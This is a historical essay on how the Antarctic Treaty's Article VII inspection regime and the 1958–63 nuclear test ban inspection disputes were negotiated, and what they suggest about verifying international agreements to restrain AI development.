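# Inspection in the 1959 Antarctic Treaty and what it implies for AI restraint agreements

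## The Antarctic Treaty's inspection article and how it was agreed

Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959: Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Chile, France, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Africa, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The treaty reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes, bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests there, and suspends disputes over who owns the land. Article VII gives observers freedom of access to all areas of the continent at any time. The Soviet Union accepted that article while its negotiators in Geneva were resisting on-site inspection in the nuclear test ban talks.

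Two hostile nuclear powers let each other's inspectors go everywhere in Antarctica, and their reasons can help us judge whether rivals would do the same under an AI restraint agreement, meaning an agreement between states to limit, pause or forbid some development or use of AI. A government considering such an agreement has to ask how it would know that the others were keeping it. If the agreement capped frontier training runs, the computations that produce the most capable AI models of their time, the answer might involve foreign inspectors inside data centres.

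A state can monitor its treaty partners from a distance by national technical means, which are its own satellites, seismographs and other sensors operating outside the other side's territory. Intrusive verification requires access to a party's own sites, equipment or records. Its simplest form is on-site inspection, in which foreign or international observers visit a place to check that a party is keeping the treaty. A government weighing such a treaty faces two possible losses. The loss from restraint is what it gives up by not doing what the treaty forbids. The loss from exposure is the harm it suffers when inspectors learn things the treaty does not concern, such as seeing a missile plant while looking for an underground nuclear test. Either loss can be small while the other is ruinous, and much of the argument about 1959 is over which was small for the Soviet Union in Antarctica.

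### Seven claims and a Soviet presence

Seven of the twelve signatories claimed parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlap on the Antarctic Peninsula. *The Antarctic Settlement of 1959* (Hayton, 1960) points out that the British sector includes all of the Argentine one and all but the westernmost ten degrees of the Chilean one. The United States and the Soviet Union claimed nothing and recognised no claims, but each reserved the right to make one later. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023) still describes the United States and Russia as maintaining a "basis of claim". The dispute had not become an armed one. In May 1958, Time's *The Peaceful Pole* described nations in Antarctica as ones that "wrangle over claims but do not bristle with arms".

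The International Geophysical Year, a worldwide programme of earth science that ran from 1 July 1957 to the end of 1958, changed the situation. Its chief concerns, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on it, were Antarctica and the launching of satellites. The Soviet Union took a leading part. By February 1958 it had five Antarctic bases and was setting up another, according to the CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* (1958), and only the American effort was larger. All the Soviet bases were in the sector that Australia claims. The scientists had worked under a gentleman's agreement that nobody would use the programme for political gain, but Hayton notes that the agreement lapsed when the programme ended. From 1 January 1959, until a treaty came into force, every expedition could again count towards a territorial claim.

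American officials worried about this on two counts, territory and bases. At a meeting on 10 January, recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958), a senior diplomat named Murphy told the heads of the armed services to expect "an increasingly aggressive policy" from the Soviet Union in Antarctica. Paul Daniels, the ambassador who handled the Department's Antarctic business, asked whether the Soviets could "be better controlled in or out" of an international regime. Two weeks later, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958) for 24 January, he argued that a regime would give the United States a basis for observing and controlling Soviet activities, and that the Soviets would probably redouble their efforts to improve their position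 if they were left out. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, objected that the United States lives up to its agreements and the Soviets do not. Daniels replied that the United States would still have a better chance of seeing what the Soviets were up to, which was a good reply because it holds even if the other side cheats.

At a National Security Council meeting with President Eisenhower on 6 March 1958, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the Soviet Union out of any Antarctic arrangement (National Security Council, 1958). Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had once agreed, but had since concluded that the other interested countries would not support exclusion and that only force would remove the Soviets from the continent. He therefore favoured demilitarizing the whole area, thinking less of the immediate future than of the next twenty years or more. Burke, speaking for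 the Chiefs, doubted that bases in the Antarctic were practicable. Donald Quarles, the acting defence secretary, warned against any agreement that the United States could not enforce, and expected enforcement to be expensive and to fall largely on the country. Eisenhower foresaw a "very tough inspection problem" once there was an agreement.

The CIA's analysts had no evidence of current Soviet military interest in Antarctica beyond the potential military value of the scientific data. They thought Moscow would probably attend a conference if no country made new territorial claims first, but that working out any military neutralization "would present difficulties". So the officials who prepared the American proposal expected the military clauses, and the inspection that went with them, to be the difficult part.

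### What the treaty forbids and what it suspends

Article I of *The Antarctic Treaty* reserves the continent for peaceful purposes only and forbids "any measures of a military nature", such as bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and the testing of any type of weapon. This is demilitarization, a ban on all military measures in an area. American officers had disliked the word. At the meeting of 24 January 1958 Burke pointed out that a civilian airfield could easily be converted to military use, and General Eddleman preferred "non-militarization", by which he meant a ban on purely military use. Their concern was partly practical, since the Navy ran much of the American programme. The second paragraph of Article I addresses this concern by allowing military personnel and equipment for scientific research or any other peaceful purpose. An inspector who finds a navy transport plane on the ice therefore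 has to judge what it is there to do, because its presence alone breaks no rule.

Under Article IV, a state that signs the treaty does not give up any territorial claim or "basis of claim", or commit itself to recognising anyone else's. Nothing anyone does while the treaty is in force can support, weaken or create a claim, and no state may assert a new claim or enlarge an old one. So when Soviet observers visit a station in the Australian sector, neither country concedes anything about the claim. This matters later for the view that inspection was tolerable because the ground was nobody's settled territory.

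Article V forbids all nuclear explosions in Antarctica and the disposal of radioactive waste there. Article I already bans weapons tests, so Article V extends the ban to peaceful nuclear explosions, meaning those for science or engineering. Under Article V's second paragraph, if all the Consultative Parties (the states entitled to take part in the treaty's decision-making meetings and to appoint observers) join a general agreement on nuclear energy, its rules will also apply in Antarctica.

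Article VI draws the boundary at 60° South and includes the ice shelves, the thick floating sheets that extend the coast out to sea. It also provides that nothing in the treaty affects any state's rights on the high seas within that area. In 1960, Hayton questioned whether permanent ice counts as land or sea, because surveys had begun to show that much of West Antarctica is a group of mountain-top islands surrounded by ice that is solid to below sea level. He proposed that lawyers treat such ice as land. The drafters had already settled the most practical part of the question by naming the ice shelves, so a station on one of these floating sheets falls under the treaty.

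Two articles on science also let foreigners see much of what happens at each other's stations. Article II preserves the freedom of research of the International Geophysical Year. Article III commits the parties, as far as is practicable, to exchange plans, results and scientific personnel. It would be hard to keep an installation secret from a Soviet meteorologist wintering at an American station, even though he is not there as an inspector.

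### Article VII, paragraph by paragraph

The article's first paragraph gives each Consultative Party the right to designate observers, who must be its own nationals. It sends their names to the other Consultative Parties and tells them when an appointment ends. The article gives the others no right to object to a name. The original twelve parties hold the right to designate observers permanently. A state that joins later holds it only while it shows its interest by "substantial scientific research activity" in Antarctica, such as a station or an expedition, so in practice it must do the same kind of work as the governments it inspects.

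The second paragraph, the core of the article, gives each observer "complete freedom of access at any time to any or all areas of Antarctica". It sets no notice period or annual quota of visits. A government does not have to state a suspicion before inspecting, and the treaty does not restrict observers to an agreed list of sites.

The second paragraph lets observers travel, and the third requires that all stations, installations and equipment be open to inspection at all times, along with all ships and aircraft "at points of discharging or embarking cargoes or personnel in Antarctica". The drafters made no exception for secret equipment and gave station commanders no right to close off a room. This provision matters most for how much a state exposes by accepting inspection, because its rivals can inspect whatever it brings to Antarctica.

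The fourth paragraph allows aerial observation over any area at any time. The right belongs to the Consultative Party itself, so a government can fly over another's station without designating observers.

The fifth paragraph requires every party, including those that may not appoint observers, to report its activities in Antarctica. When the treaty enters into force for a state, that state must inform the others of all expeditions by its ships or nationals, or organised in or setting out from its territory; all stations that its nationals occupy; and any military personnel or equipment that it means to bring in for the peaceful purposes that Article I allows. After that, it must give them advance notice of the same things. Hayton notes that governments had already exchanged much of this information, but informally and often only on request, and he expected the new duty to "keep many hands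 busy" in foreign offices and navy departments. An observer can learn from the notices where to look and what ought to be there. If he finds a station or a military unit that no party has reported, he has found a breach without having to judge anybody's intentions.

Other articles support the right of inspection. Under Article VIII, observers and their staffs answer only to the courts of their own country for what they do in Antarctica as part of their duties, so no host or claimant can arrest them for inspecting. Under Article IX, observers' reports go to the representatives of the Consultative Parties. The same article lets parties exercise their treaty rights from the day the treaty enters into force, whether or not the Consultative Parties have agreed on measures to help them do so, so no government could delay inspection by holding out for detailed rules.

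### Where the right of inspection ends

The sea is the largest gap in the inspection system. Article VI protects the rights of all states on the high seas, and Article VII opens ships to inspection only at the points where they load or unload in Antarctica, so observers cannot inspect a vessel that stays offshore. They could inspect a submarine base on the coast, but not a submarine on patrol. Hayton cites a 1959 article in the magazine *Missiles and Rockets* that reported worry about Soviet submarines launching missiles from the region, and the CIA's analysts had listed submarine basing among the conceivable, though unlikely, Soviet uses of it. The United States nevertheless wanted the high seas excluded. The State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, part of the delegation's instructions for the conference, lists the exclusion among the provisions that Washington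 should strongly support.

The rule on nationality also limits inspection because it leaves the treaty without an international inspectorate. Each government sends and pays for its own people, and a government that cannot reach a remote station cannot use its right to inspect it. Quarles's 1958 forecast that the burden would fall mainly on the United States follows from this arrangement. But the rule has an advantage for suspicious states, which do not have to trust the competence or neutrality of officials they did not choose.

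Article VII is also limited to places and things in Antarctica. It does not mention taking samples, copying records or questioning staff, and it gives no access to the home laboratories that supply an expedition's equipment and receive its data. The Consultative Parties receive inspection reports and can discuss them, but a report triggers no further procedure, and no body exists to rule on a breach. Under Article XI, a dispute goes to the International Court of Justice only if every party to it agrees. A state that turned observers away would clearly violate the treaty, but the others could not take it to court without its consent.

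### The preparatory talks

The United States sent its invitation to eleven governments on 2 May 1958. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning Antarctica*, announced it the next day and proposed "joint administrative arrangements" to keep the continent peaceful. Instead of a joint administration, the treaty set up periodic meetings of the parties and left inspection to each party separately.

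Diplomats from the twelve countries then met informally in Washington for well over a year. *Preparatory meetings for the Antarctic Treaty, 1958–59*, an article based on the papers of the American admiral George Dufek, traces the draft treaty to the first 26 of these meetings. At the twenty-sixth, on 11 November 1958, the American delegation submitted draft articles, one of which provided for observers.

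Daniels and the Soviet embassy's first secretary, Yuri Filippov, discussed that draft on 28 April 1959 and agreed that both sides might accept removing any numerical limit on observers. On 11 May the Soviet ambassador, Mikhail Menshikov, invited Daniels to lunch and went through the points on which the two countries might still differ. Daniels's account of the lunch, the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959), covers inspection in three sentences. Menshikov brought up the article on observers, Daniels reminded him of the understanding with Filippov, and Menshikov answered that he did not then foresee any major difficulties with the provision.

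Earlier in the same conversation, Daniels had suggested that the treaty should let parties use military personnel as inspectors. This meant that American servicemen might inspect Soviet stations in any number, but Menshikov, the Soviet ambassador, "gave no evidence of disagreement". The final text does not mention inspection as a use of military personnel, but "any other peaceful purpose" in Article I is broad enough to cover it.

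Daniels did not record on 11 May which government had asked for the limit on observer numbers, what figure it had in mind or why it wanted one. The draft under discussion was American, so the limit was probably in an American text. But the American delegation had been meeting with eleven other governments for six months before it submitted the draft, so the idea may have come from one of them. A claimant state might have disliked having many foreign officials travel through its sector, or either superpower might have feared that the other would land a large party and call its members observers. Both motives are guesses, and Daniels's note gives no evidence for one over the other. He wrote that removal "might be mutually acceptable", which suggests that neither side was defending the limit strongly by then. Removing it worked against secrecy, because a cap would have protected Soviet stations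 as much as American ones.

This account comes only from the American side, so it records what Menshikov was willing to tell Daniels but not what Moscow had decided or why. Later meetings support it, however. Filippov and Mikhail Smirnovsky, the embassy's counselor, called on Daniels on 12 and 14 May to go over everything that was pending. According to the State Department's editors, Daniels concluded from these visits that the two countries still disagreed only about accession to the treaty and the settlement of disputes. Inspection was therefore no longer in dispute between them five months before the conference opened.

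Inspection nevertheless stayed on the agenda. On 18 September Daniels circulated a draft list of subjects for the conference, which the Australian Embassy (1959) cabled home. The fourth item was observation, with the word "inspection" in brackets, to ensure peaceful use and observance of the treaty. Diplomats had been working from draft articles for almost a year, although informants told The Press (1959), a New Zealand newspaper, that there was no draft treaty, only a set of ten principles.

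### The Washington conference

The conference met from 15 October to 1 December 1959. The American instructions listed "an effective right of inspection by the U.S. of all activities in Antarctica" among the provisions without which the United States would not sign. Compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court was on a lower-priority list of provisions to press for and perhaps give up. According to Phleger (1959), in *Memorandum From the Head of the U.S. Delegation*, the conference started from the draft articles that the preparatory committee had last considered. Delegates therefore began with a text on inspection that the two superpowers had already gone over together.

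The State Department's published documents on the period give a rough measure of how little trouble the article then caused. The volume covers the conference on pages 580 to 632. The counts below come from the State Department's *Index*, which shows on which of these 53 pages each subject comes up.

| Subject | Conference pages in the index | Outcome in the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions and waste | 26 | Article V: a complete ban on both |
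| Accession by other states | 23 | Article XIII: open to members of the United Nations; others need the consent of every Consultative Party |
| Territorial claims | 15 | Article IV: existing positions preserved, no new claims |
| Settlement of disputes | 5 | Article XI: the International Court only with the consent of all parties to the dispute |
| Inspection | 1 | Article VII |

This measure is rough because the index misses passing remarks, such as Menshikov's at the lunch in May, and page counts do not show how heated the remarks were. But a difference of one page against 26 is too large for these flaws to explain. Inspection appears on twelve earlier pages of the volume, and the index places the working papers of the preparatory talks on seven of them. So the delegates had dealt with the subject before October.

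The dispute over accession had the most to do with the Cold War. At the lunch in May, Menshikov had said he did not understand why other interested countries should not be able to join the treaty once it existed. The Soviet Union had also tried to widen the conference itself, and Poland, which had sent its own party to Antarctica in collaboration with the Soviet programme, asked for a seat. American instructions ruled out accession by states outside the United Nations and its specialised agencies, which would keep out Communist governments that Washington did not recognise. They also ruled out countries with "a merely political interest" in the continent. The compromise in Article XIII let any member of the United Nations join and gave each Consultative Party a veto over any other state's accession. Article IX reserved the decision-making meetings for states that did research, and only states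 entitled to attend those meetings could appoint observers.

The United States and Britain wanted some compulsory jurisdiction over disputes but failed to get it. Hayton reports that the Soviet Union and the Latin American states refused obligatory adjudication, in line with their long-held positions. Yet in Article VII of the same treaty, the Soviet Union agreed to let foreign observers watch its conduct in Antarctica without restriction.

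France caused the main difficulty over claims. On 16 October its representative handed the Americans and Australians a version of Article IV without the provision that signing does not commit a party to recognise another's claim. The American delegation replied that it could not accept a treaty without that provision, and the final text contains it. On this question the United States and the Soviet Union, neither of which recognised any claim, sided against France, a claimant. Time reported from the conference that the United States and Russia were "in thorough agreement", which it called a rarity.

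Negotiators took longest to agree on nuclear explosions. Musto argues in *Cold Calculations*, a history of the nuclear ban in Antarctica, that no nation opposed the ban more than the United States, which wanted to keep open the possibility of peaceful explosions. According to Phleger's *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica*, the Soviet delegates argued in early November that exceptions to a ban would, among other things, "complicate the problem of inspection". They were treating inspection as a settled feature of the treaty and using it to support their own demand for a ban without exceptions.

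It is thus fair to say that Washington and Moscow agreed on Article VII "without controversy", although at some stage somebody wanted to limit the number of observers, and there is no sign that the Soviets were enthusiastic. Vasily Kuznetsov, the deputy foreign minister who led the Soviet delegation, later attributed the conference's success to "favourable conditions", a phrase that Beck quotes. The treaty came into force on 23 June 1961, after all twelve signatories had ratified it. The State Department's *Report on the Second Consultative Meeting Under the Antarctic Treaty*, written by American diplomats the following year, described the Soviet attitude as friendly and cooperative, as it had been in Washington. It noted that the Soviet representatives had so far avoided any reference to the inspection provisions, but that one of them had now spoken in a working group about an agenda item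 on the exchange of information under the fifth paragraph of Article VII.

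## What the Soviet Union refused and offered in the nuclear test talks

While its diplomats in Washington were accepting observers anywhere in Antarctica, the Soviet Union was negotiating with the United States and Britain in Geneva over a nuclear test ban that would have sent foreign inspectors into Soviet territory. The Geneva talks opened on 31 October 1958 and broke down several times before they led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963. Soviet negotiators offered two or three inspections a year on Soviet soil, dropped the offer, renewed it and then dropped it for good, so the common summary that Moscow allowed inspection in Antarctica and refused it at home is too simple.

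### Why a test ban seemed to need inspectors

A nuclear explosion in the open air is hard to hide because it produces pressure waves, a radio signal and radioactive debris that drifts across borders. From a distance, an explosion deep underground may be detectable only as a tremor, which could also be an earthquake. In July and August 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to assess how well instruments could tell the two apart. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, written for the CIA, they concluded that a dense enough network of seismographs could identify at least 90 per cent of disturbances as strong as a five-kiloton explosion and locate them to within about five miles. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT.) That left perhaps 100 unidentified events a year, even without counting smaller ones. A government that had carried out a test could claim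 that it was an earthquake, and only a visit to the site could settle the matter.

The visit itself would be laborious. A circle with a five-mile radius covers nearly 80 square miles, and a team would have to search it for recently used mine shafts, tunnels, excavations and instruments. If the suspicion was strong enough, the team might have to drill many hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. Scoville thought the search would be easier in deserted country, since signs of human activity mean little where people live and work. In an inhabited district, then, inspectors would have to look closely at ordinary mines and roads, and they would also see whatever else was there, which could do the inspected country considerable harm.

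The scientists recommended 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land and about ten on ships, with visits to places where the network had recorded unexplained events. Each post would need about 30 specialists, so the land posts alone would employ around 5,000. The Western delegation had first calculated that monitoring explosions down to one kiloton would take 650 posts, while the Soviet delegation put the number at 100. Once both sides agreed to design the network for five kilotons, the Western figure fell to between 160 and 170 and the Soviet figure rose to 130. The Soviet delegation accepted the Western figure shortly before the conference closed.

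The Soviet side made a harder concession on aircraft. Western scientists wanted planes to collect debris. The Soviet side resisted for weeks, raising technical objections that Scoville considered unsound and attributed to fear of aerial spying. It then agreed that when the network needed air samples over a country, that country's own aircraft would fly predetermined routes with foreign observers on board. Scoville called this the first major political concession of the conference. But the Western governments had insisted that the meeting was purely technical, so the Soviet scientists had agreed only on what a control system would need, and their government had not promised to accept one. Eisenhower welcomed the report and offered to negotiate a treaty based on it.

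### The veto, the staff and the quota

The diplomats who met in October had to decide who could order an inspection. The Western plan gave that power to an international control commission. The Soviet delegation wanted each nuclear power to have a veto over the commission's important decisions, which would have let Moscow stop a team from visiting the Soviet Union. The State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, a list of American papers from the period, includes a record of Dulles discussing the Soviet veto proposal by telephone around the end of January 1959. Early in March, news reports that Washington and London had agreed to a Soviet "veto list" worried the American delegation.

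The two sides also disagreed about the nationality of the system's staff. In February 1959 the chief Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, objected to international staffing of the posts in the three nuclear powers, as the New Zealand Press Association's *Deadlock at Geneva* reported. He added that Moscow would have no confidence in such staffing even in India, Sweden and Mexico. Moscow seems to have feared that international staff would favour the West when they interpreted doubtful signals. Espionage cannot explain the second objection, since a post in Mexico would reveal nothing about Soviet missile plants. The composition of the inspection teams was still holding up the talks in late 1959, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Scores Truman on Testing* (1959), a newsletter by scientists who wanted a ban.

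Both disputes arose because the plan called for an international inspectorate. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history of the talks, criticises American planners for modelling the control of nuclear weapons on universal bodies such as the United Nations, without much thought about what the task required. Under the Antarctic Treaty each government decides for itself when to send its own nationals, so there is no commission where a government could use a veto and no international staff to divide among countries. That design would probably not have saved the Geneva talks, though, because a government that distrusted international staff in Sweden would hardly have let American officials choose where to go inside Russia.

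Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, suggested a way round the veto when he visited Moscow early in 1959. Each side would have the right to a fixed number of inspections a year, which nobody could refuse. That spring Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, took up the idea, at about the time his diplomats in Washington were agreeing to drop any limit on observers in Antarctica. A quota guarantees the inspecting side some visits and limits what foreigners can see. The negotiators then had to agree on the number.

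The technical case for inspection was growing stronger, at least to the Americans. Underground tests in late 1958 had convinced American scientists that the experts had been too optimistic about seismographs. In May 1959 the Soviet side refused to hold technical talks on seismic detection and criteria for inspections, according to the State Department list. By July American officials were discussing whether a government could muffle an explosion by firing it in a large underground cavity. Technical talks began on 25 November but ended badly. On 29 December Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, blamed "politically guided Soviet experts" and reported that no satisfactory agreement was in sight. A few weeks later, American officials drafting answers for the president conceded in *Geneva Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament* that the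 talks had left the whole basis for on-site inspection unresolved.

In February 1960 Washington therefore proposed to ban only those tests that it thought inspectors and instruments could police. Eisenhower (1960), in *The President's News Conference*, described this as ending tests "in all the environments that can now be effectively controlled". The ban would cover underground tests only above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, according to the *Briefing Paper for the President's Press Conference* (1960) for 27 April, and some scientists had already told Congress that even the planned 180 stations were too few. By August, when the conference went into recess, it had received proposals and counter-proposals on inspection quotas, which the *Briefing Paper for the President's Press Conference* for 24 August lists among the key issues still open.

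### The numbers

Most of the figures in the table below come from two letters to Khrushchev, one from John F. Kennedy and the other from Kennedy and Macmillan jointly.

| Period | Inspections a year the West asked for | Inspections a year Moscow offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | Twelve to twenty | Two or three |
| Spring 1962 | Twelve to twenty | None |
| December 1962 | Eight to ten | Two or three |
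| Spring 1963 | Seven | Three |
| July 1963 | Inspection for a full ban, none for a partial one | None |

The Soviet figure in the first row is the least certain. Accounts of the talks usually date an offer of three to July 1960, but the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, presents the offer of two or three as new in December 1962. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, wrote that month that Moscow had indicated the figure "some time ago". The offer was therefore older than the IAEA's account implies, though Kennedy gave no date for it.

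Soviet policy then hardened. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the Geneva conference collapsed a few months later. When the talks restarted in a larger disarmament committee, Soviet representatives rejected any international inspection inside their country to investigate unexplained tremors. The United States and Britain protested in a joint statement of April 1962, reprinted in HistoryCentral's *Telegram From the Department of State* (1962).

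On 19 December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev renewed his offer of two or three inspections a year. He seems to have believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told Vasily Kuznetsov, who had led the Soviet delegation at the Antarctic conference, that Washington might accept two to four. Dean told Kennedy that he had mentioned only eight to ten. If Khrushchev did think Washington would accept two to four, he would have seen his offer as an acceptance and the American reply as an increased demand. Kennedy saw eight to ten as a large concession and had hoped for a similar one from Moscow. On 7 January Khrushchev answered that inspection was in general unnecessary and that he was agreeing to two or three a year only for the sake of a treaty.

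By 15 April 1963 the Western figure was seven. In a joint letter that day, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State* (1963), Kennedy and Macmillan told Khrushchev that the difference between three and seven "should not be impossible to resolve". They added that the two numbers came from different reasoning. Western governments wanted a number that bore some relation to how many tremors the instruments would leave unexplained, while Khrushchev treated it as a political concession.

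A rough calculation shows why the gap between three and seven inspections a year might have mattered. Suppose that the instruments left 50 unexplained events a year in the Soviet Union, that inspectors chose among them at random, and that a visit always exposed a test. A government that cheated once in a year would then run a 6 per cent risk of exposure under a quota of three, 14 per cent under seven and 40 per cent under twenty. If it cheated five times, the risks would be about 28, 55 and 93 per cent, so exposure would be more likely than not under a quota of seven but not under three. The figure of 50 is only an assumption. Real inspectors would pick the most suspicious events, which raises the odds of exposure, but Scoville expected deep explosions to be very difficult to identify even on the spot, which lowers them.

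Besides the number of inspections, the two sides disagreed about where inspectors could go and when to settle what they could do. Khrushchev's letter implied that inspectors should visit only earthquake zones. Kennedy objected that a tremor in a region without earthquakes would be the most suspicious kind. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, asked of the quota, "the number of what?" In March 1963 the American delegate Stelle repeated the question to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, then explained what his government meant by an inspection. Moscow wanted to fix the number first and thought the rest would follow easily. The Western governments would not fix it until they knew what an inspector could do, and Kennedy and Macmillan admitted to Khrushchev that this had produced an impasse. They suggested a quota covering several years, from which each side could draw as it needed. Khrushchev's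 first reaction was discouraging, according to informed sources in *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report from that April in Papers Past.

### The espionage objection

Khrushchev explained his objection to inspection on 15 July 1963 to Averell Harriman, the American envoy, and Lord Hailsham, the British one. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev opened by ruling out any inspection, "even 2 or 3 they had accepted before". When Harriman assured him that the United States had no intention of spying, Khrushchev compared this to a cat promising to eat only the mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room, and Khrushchev replied that the cat would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

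Several Western officials took this fear to be real. In 1958 Scoville saw it as a reason the Soviets resisted the use of aircraft and of radio techniques for detecting explosions high in the atmosphere. In July 1962 Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador, told Khrushchev that an American plan to inspect the country zone by zone was a serious attempt to meet the Soviet "preoccupation with secrecy". In his report, which the State Department published, Thompson noted that Khrushchev kept referring to the U-2, the American spy plane that Soviet forces had shot down in May 1960. Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that he was not sure he fully understood the difficulty, but he conceded that an unexplained tremor might occur beside "a highly sensitive defense installation" and called that a real problem.

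Kennedy also offered to accept any reasonable security measures while the Soviet authorities took inspectors to the site, provided that the inspectors could confirm they were in the right place and move freely within a limited area there. This would have reduced what they saw on the way, but it would not have helped if the tremor came from a place that Moscow wanted to hide.

Khrushchev's other offers show that he did not object to every foreign inspector on Soviet soil. In the July meeting he still agreed to "black boxes", which were unmanned seismic stations. He also proposed posts at railway junctions, airfields, ports and major roads within agreed zones, to prevent either side from massing forces for a surprise attack, and he would accept Western inspectors at them if Soviet inspectors could work on Western territory. When Harriman asked whether missile bases would be included, Khrushchev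 said no. All of these posts would be at places agreed beforehand, whereas an inspection after a tremor goes wherever the tremor occurred, and Moscow could not prepare every such place in advance. That difference makes the espionage objection more credible than it would be if he had refused all inspectors.

Still, this does not explain everything, because Khrushchev had been willing to allow three visits a year, which would have carried the same kind of risk. He may have thought a small risk worth taking for a full ban, then changed his mind when the West insisted on more visits. He may also have lost interest in a full ban by then. We cannot tell from the telegram.

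Some of the resistance came from Washington. Jacobson and Stein, who interviewed Eisenhower and many of the American scientists and officials involved, describe a lasting ambivalence in American policy, which sought to control nuclear weapons while relying on them for security. The State Department list for late 1959 and early 1960 includes a letter in which the defence secretary recommended resuming underground tests, and a cable reporting that foolproof detection was impossible and that the country should test again. Officials who wanted to go on testing had reason to ask for more inspections than Moscow would grant. The seismologists' doubts may still have been sincere, but the demand for inspection also served people who did not want the treaty.

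### The treaty that left underground tests out

The dispute over inspection no longer affected a treaty once both sides stopped trying to ban underground tests. On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain had proposed two drafts. One banned all tests, with international control and on-site inspection. The other banned tests everywhere except underground and required no inspection. Khrushchev offered a ban of the second kind in a speech in East Berlin in July 1963. He claimed that Western governments had blocked the same proposal before by demanding "large-scale inspection of our territory" (quoted in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, 1963). The claim was unfair to the second 1962 draft, and Harriman handed him a copy of that draft on 15 July. By the end of the meeting the three governments were discussing who should work on the text.

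They initialled the treaty on 25 July and signed it on 5 August. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, as well as underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders. It has no article on inspection, so each side relies on national technical means. The ban's scope roughly matches the scientists' 1958 judgment that their network would have a good chance of detecting and identifying explosions down to one kiloton everywhere except underground.

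The governments made an exception for outer space. In 1958 the scientists had discussed several methods of detecting explosions at very high altitude but recommended none, because nobody had enough experience of such tests. The governments banned tests in space anyway, so they were willing to accept some risk of undetected cheating where they thought it unlikely or unprofitable. They did not accept the same risk underground, where both sides had weapons to test and places to test them. The nuclear powers exploded more than 1,500 devices underground over the next thirty years. Seismologists learned from the records of these tests that they could identify explosions much better than the negotiators had believed in 1963, and by the late 1960s they could identify them as well as the governments had wanted at the time of the negotiations.

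### What officials made of the Antarctic example

There is little sign that American officials held up the Antarctic Treaty as a model for the Geneva talks, even though the Soviet Union had just agreed in writing to unlimited inspection by its chief rival. When the treaty was signed, Eisenhower said in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Antarctic Treaty* (1959) that a system of inspection would assure the peaceful use of the continent, and he presented the cooperation of the twelve governments as an example to others. The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, went further in its 2 December editorial, *Antarctic Treaty* (1959), calling the treaty "the world's first international system of arms inspection and control".

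Eisenhower held a press conference the same day, and his staff prepared an answer in case he was asked what the Antarctic Treaty meant for the Geneva talks. The answer, in the *Briefing Paper for President's Press Conference* (1959), is entirely about peaceful nuclear explosions, which the treaty forbids until there is a general agreement on them. The United States had proposed rules for such explosions in Geneva, and the staff expected those rules to apply in Antarctica too if the parties consented. The paper does not mention Article VII or suggest that observers in Antarctica might be a precedent for inspectors in the Soviet Union.

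The draft shows what the staff wanted Eisenhower to say, but not whether he said it. A reporter asked him about the test talks that morning, prompted by a Radio Moscow report of artificial earthquakes in Siberia. According to the White House's *President Eisenhower's Press and Radio Conference #176* (1959), he replied that the scientists in Geneva were considering such information and that he was more hopeful of a constructive result than he had been a few months earlier. His reply did not mention Antarctica.

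## The view that inspection was accepted because little was at stake

An obvious explanation for the Soviet Union's acceptance of inspection is that Antarctica did not matter much. Nobody kept weapons there. The whole Soviet effort consisted of six stations, about 400 people, 15 to 20 aircraft and no more than three ships, according to the CIA's draft paper *Implications of Soviet Expanson in Antarctica to the US Position* (November 1958). An American observer at one of those stations would have found scientists and their instruments, not missile plants. On this view, governments admit inspectors to places that are worth little to them and where there is little to see, so Article VII tells us almost nothing about agreements on things that governments value.

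This explanation combines two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that the Soviet Union lost little by giving up bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests in Antarctica. The second is that inspectors there could learn little that mattered beyond whether states were complying. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), an article on arms control technology, gives an example of what inspection can expose. To prove that it keeps a banned weapon off its bases, a state has to reveal where the bases are, and an enemy could attack them in a later war. A state that never wanted the weapon would still face this risk. A state can also accept inspection but object to part of the ban, as the United States did in the Antarctic talks when it insisted on inspection while trying to keep the right to set off peaceful nuclear explosions.

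### Why a state might refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, give the fullest theory of how inspection can harm the inspected state. They ask why states seldom agree to limit weapons, since building them is wasteful if both sides could settle their disputes on the same terms without them. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain this, because a state can prove that it is keeping an agreement by letting the other side inspect. They argue that access close enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to weaken the state in a later conflict.

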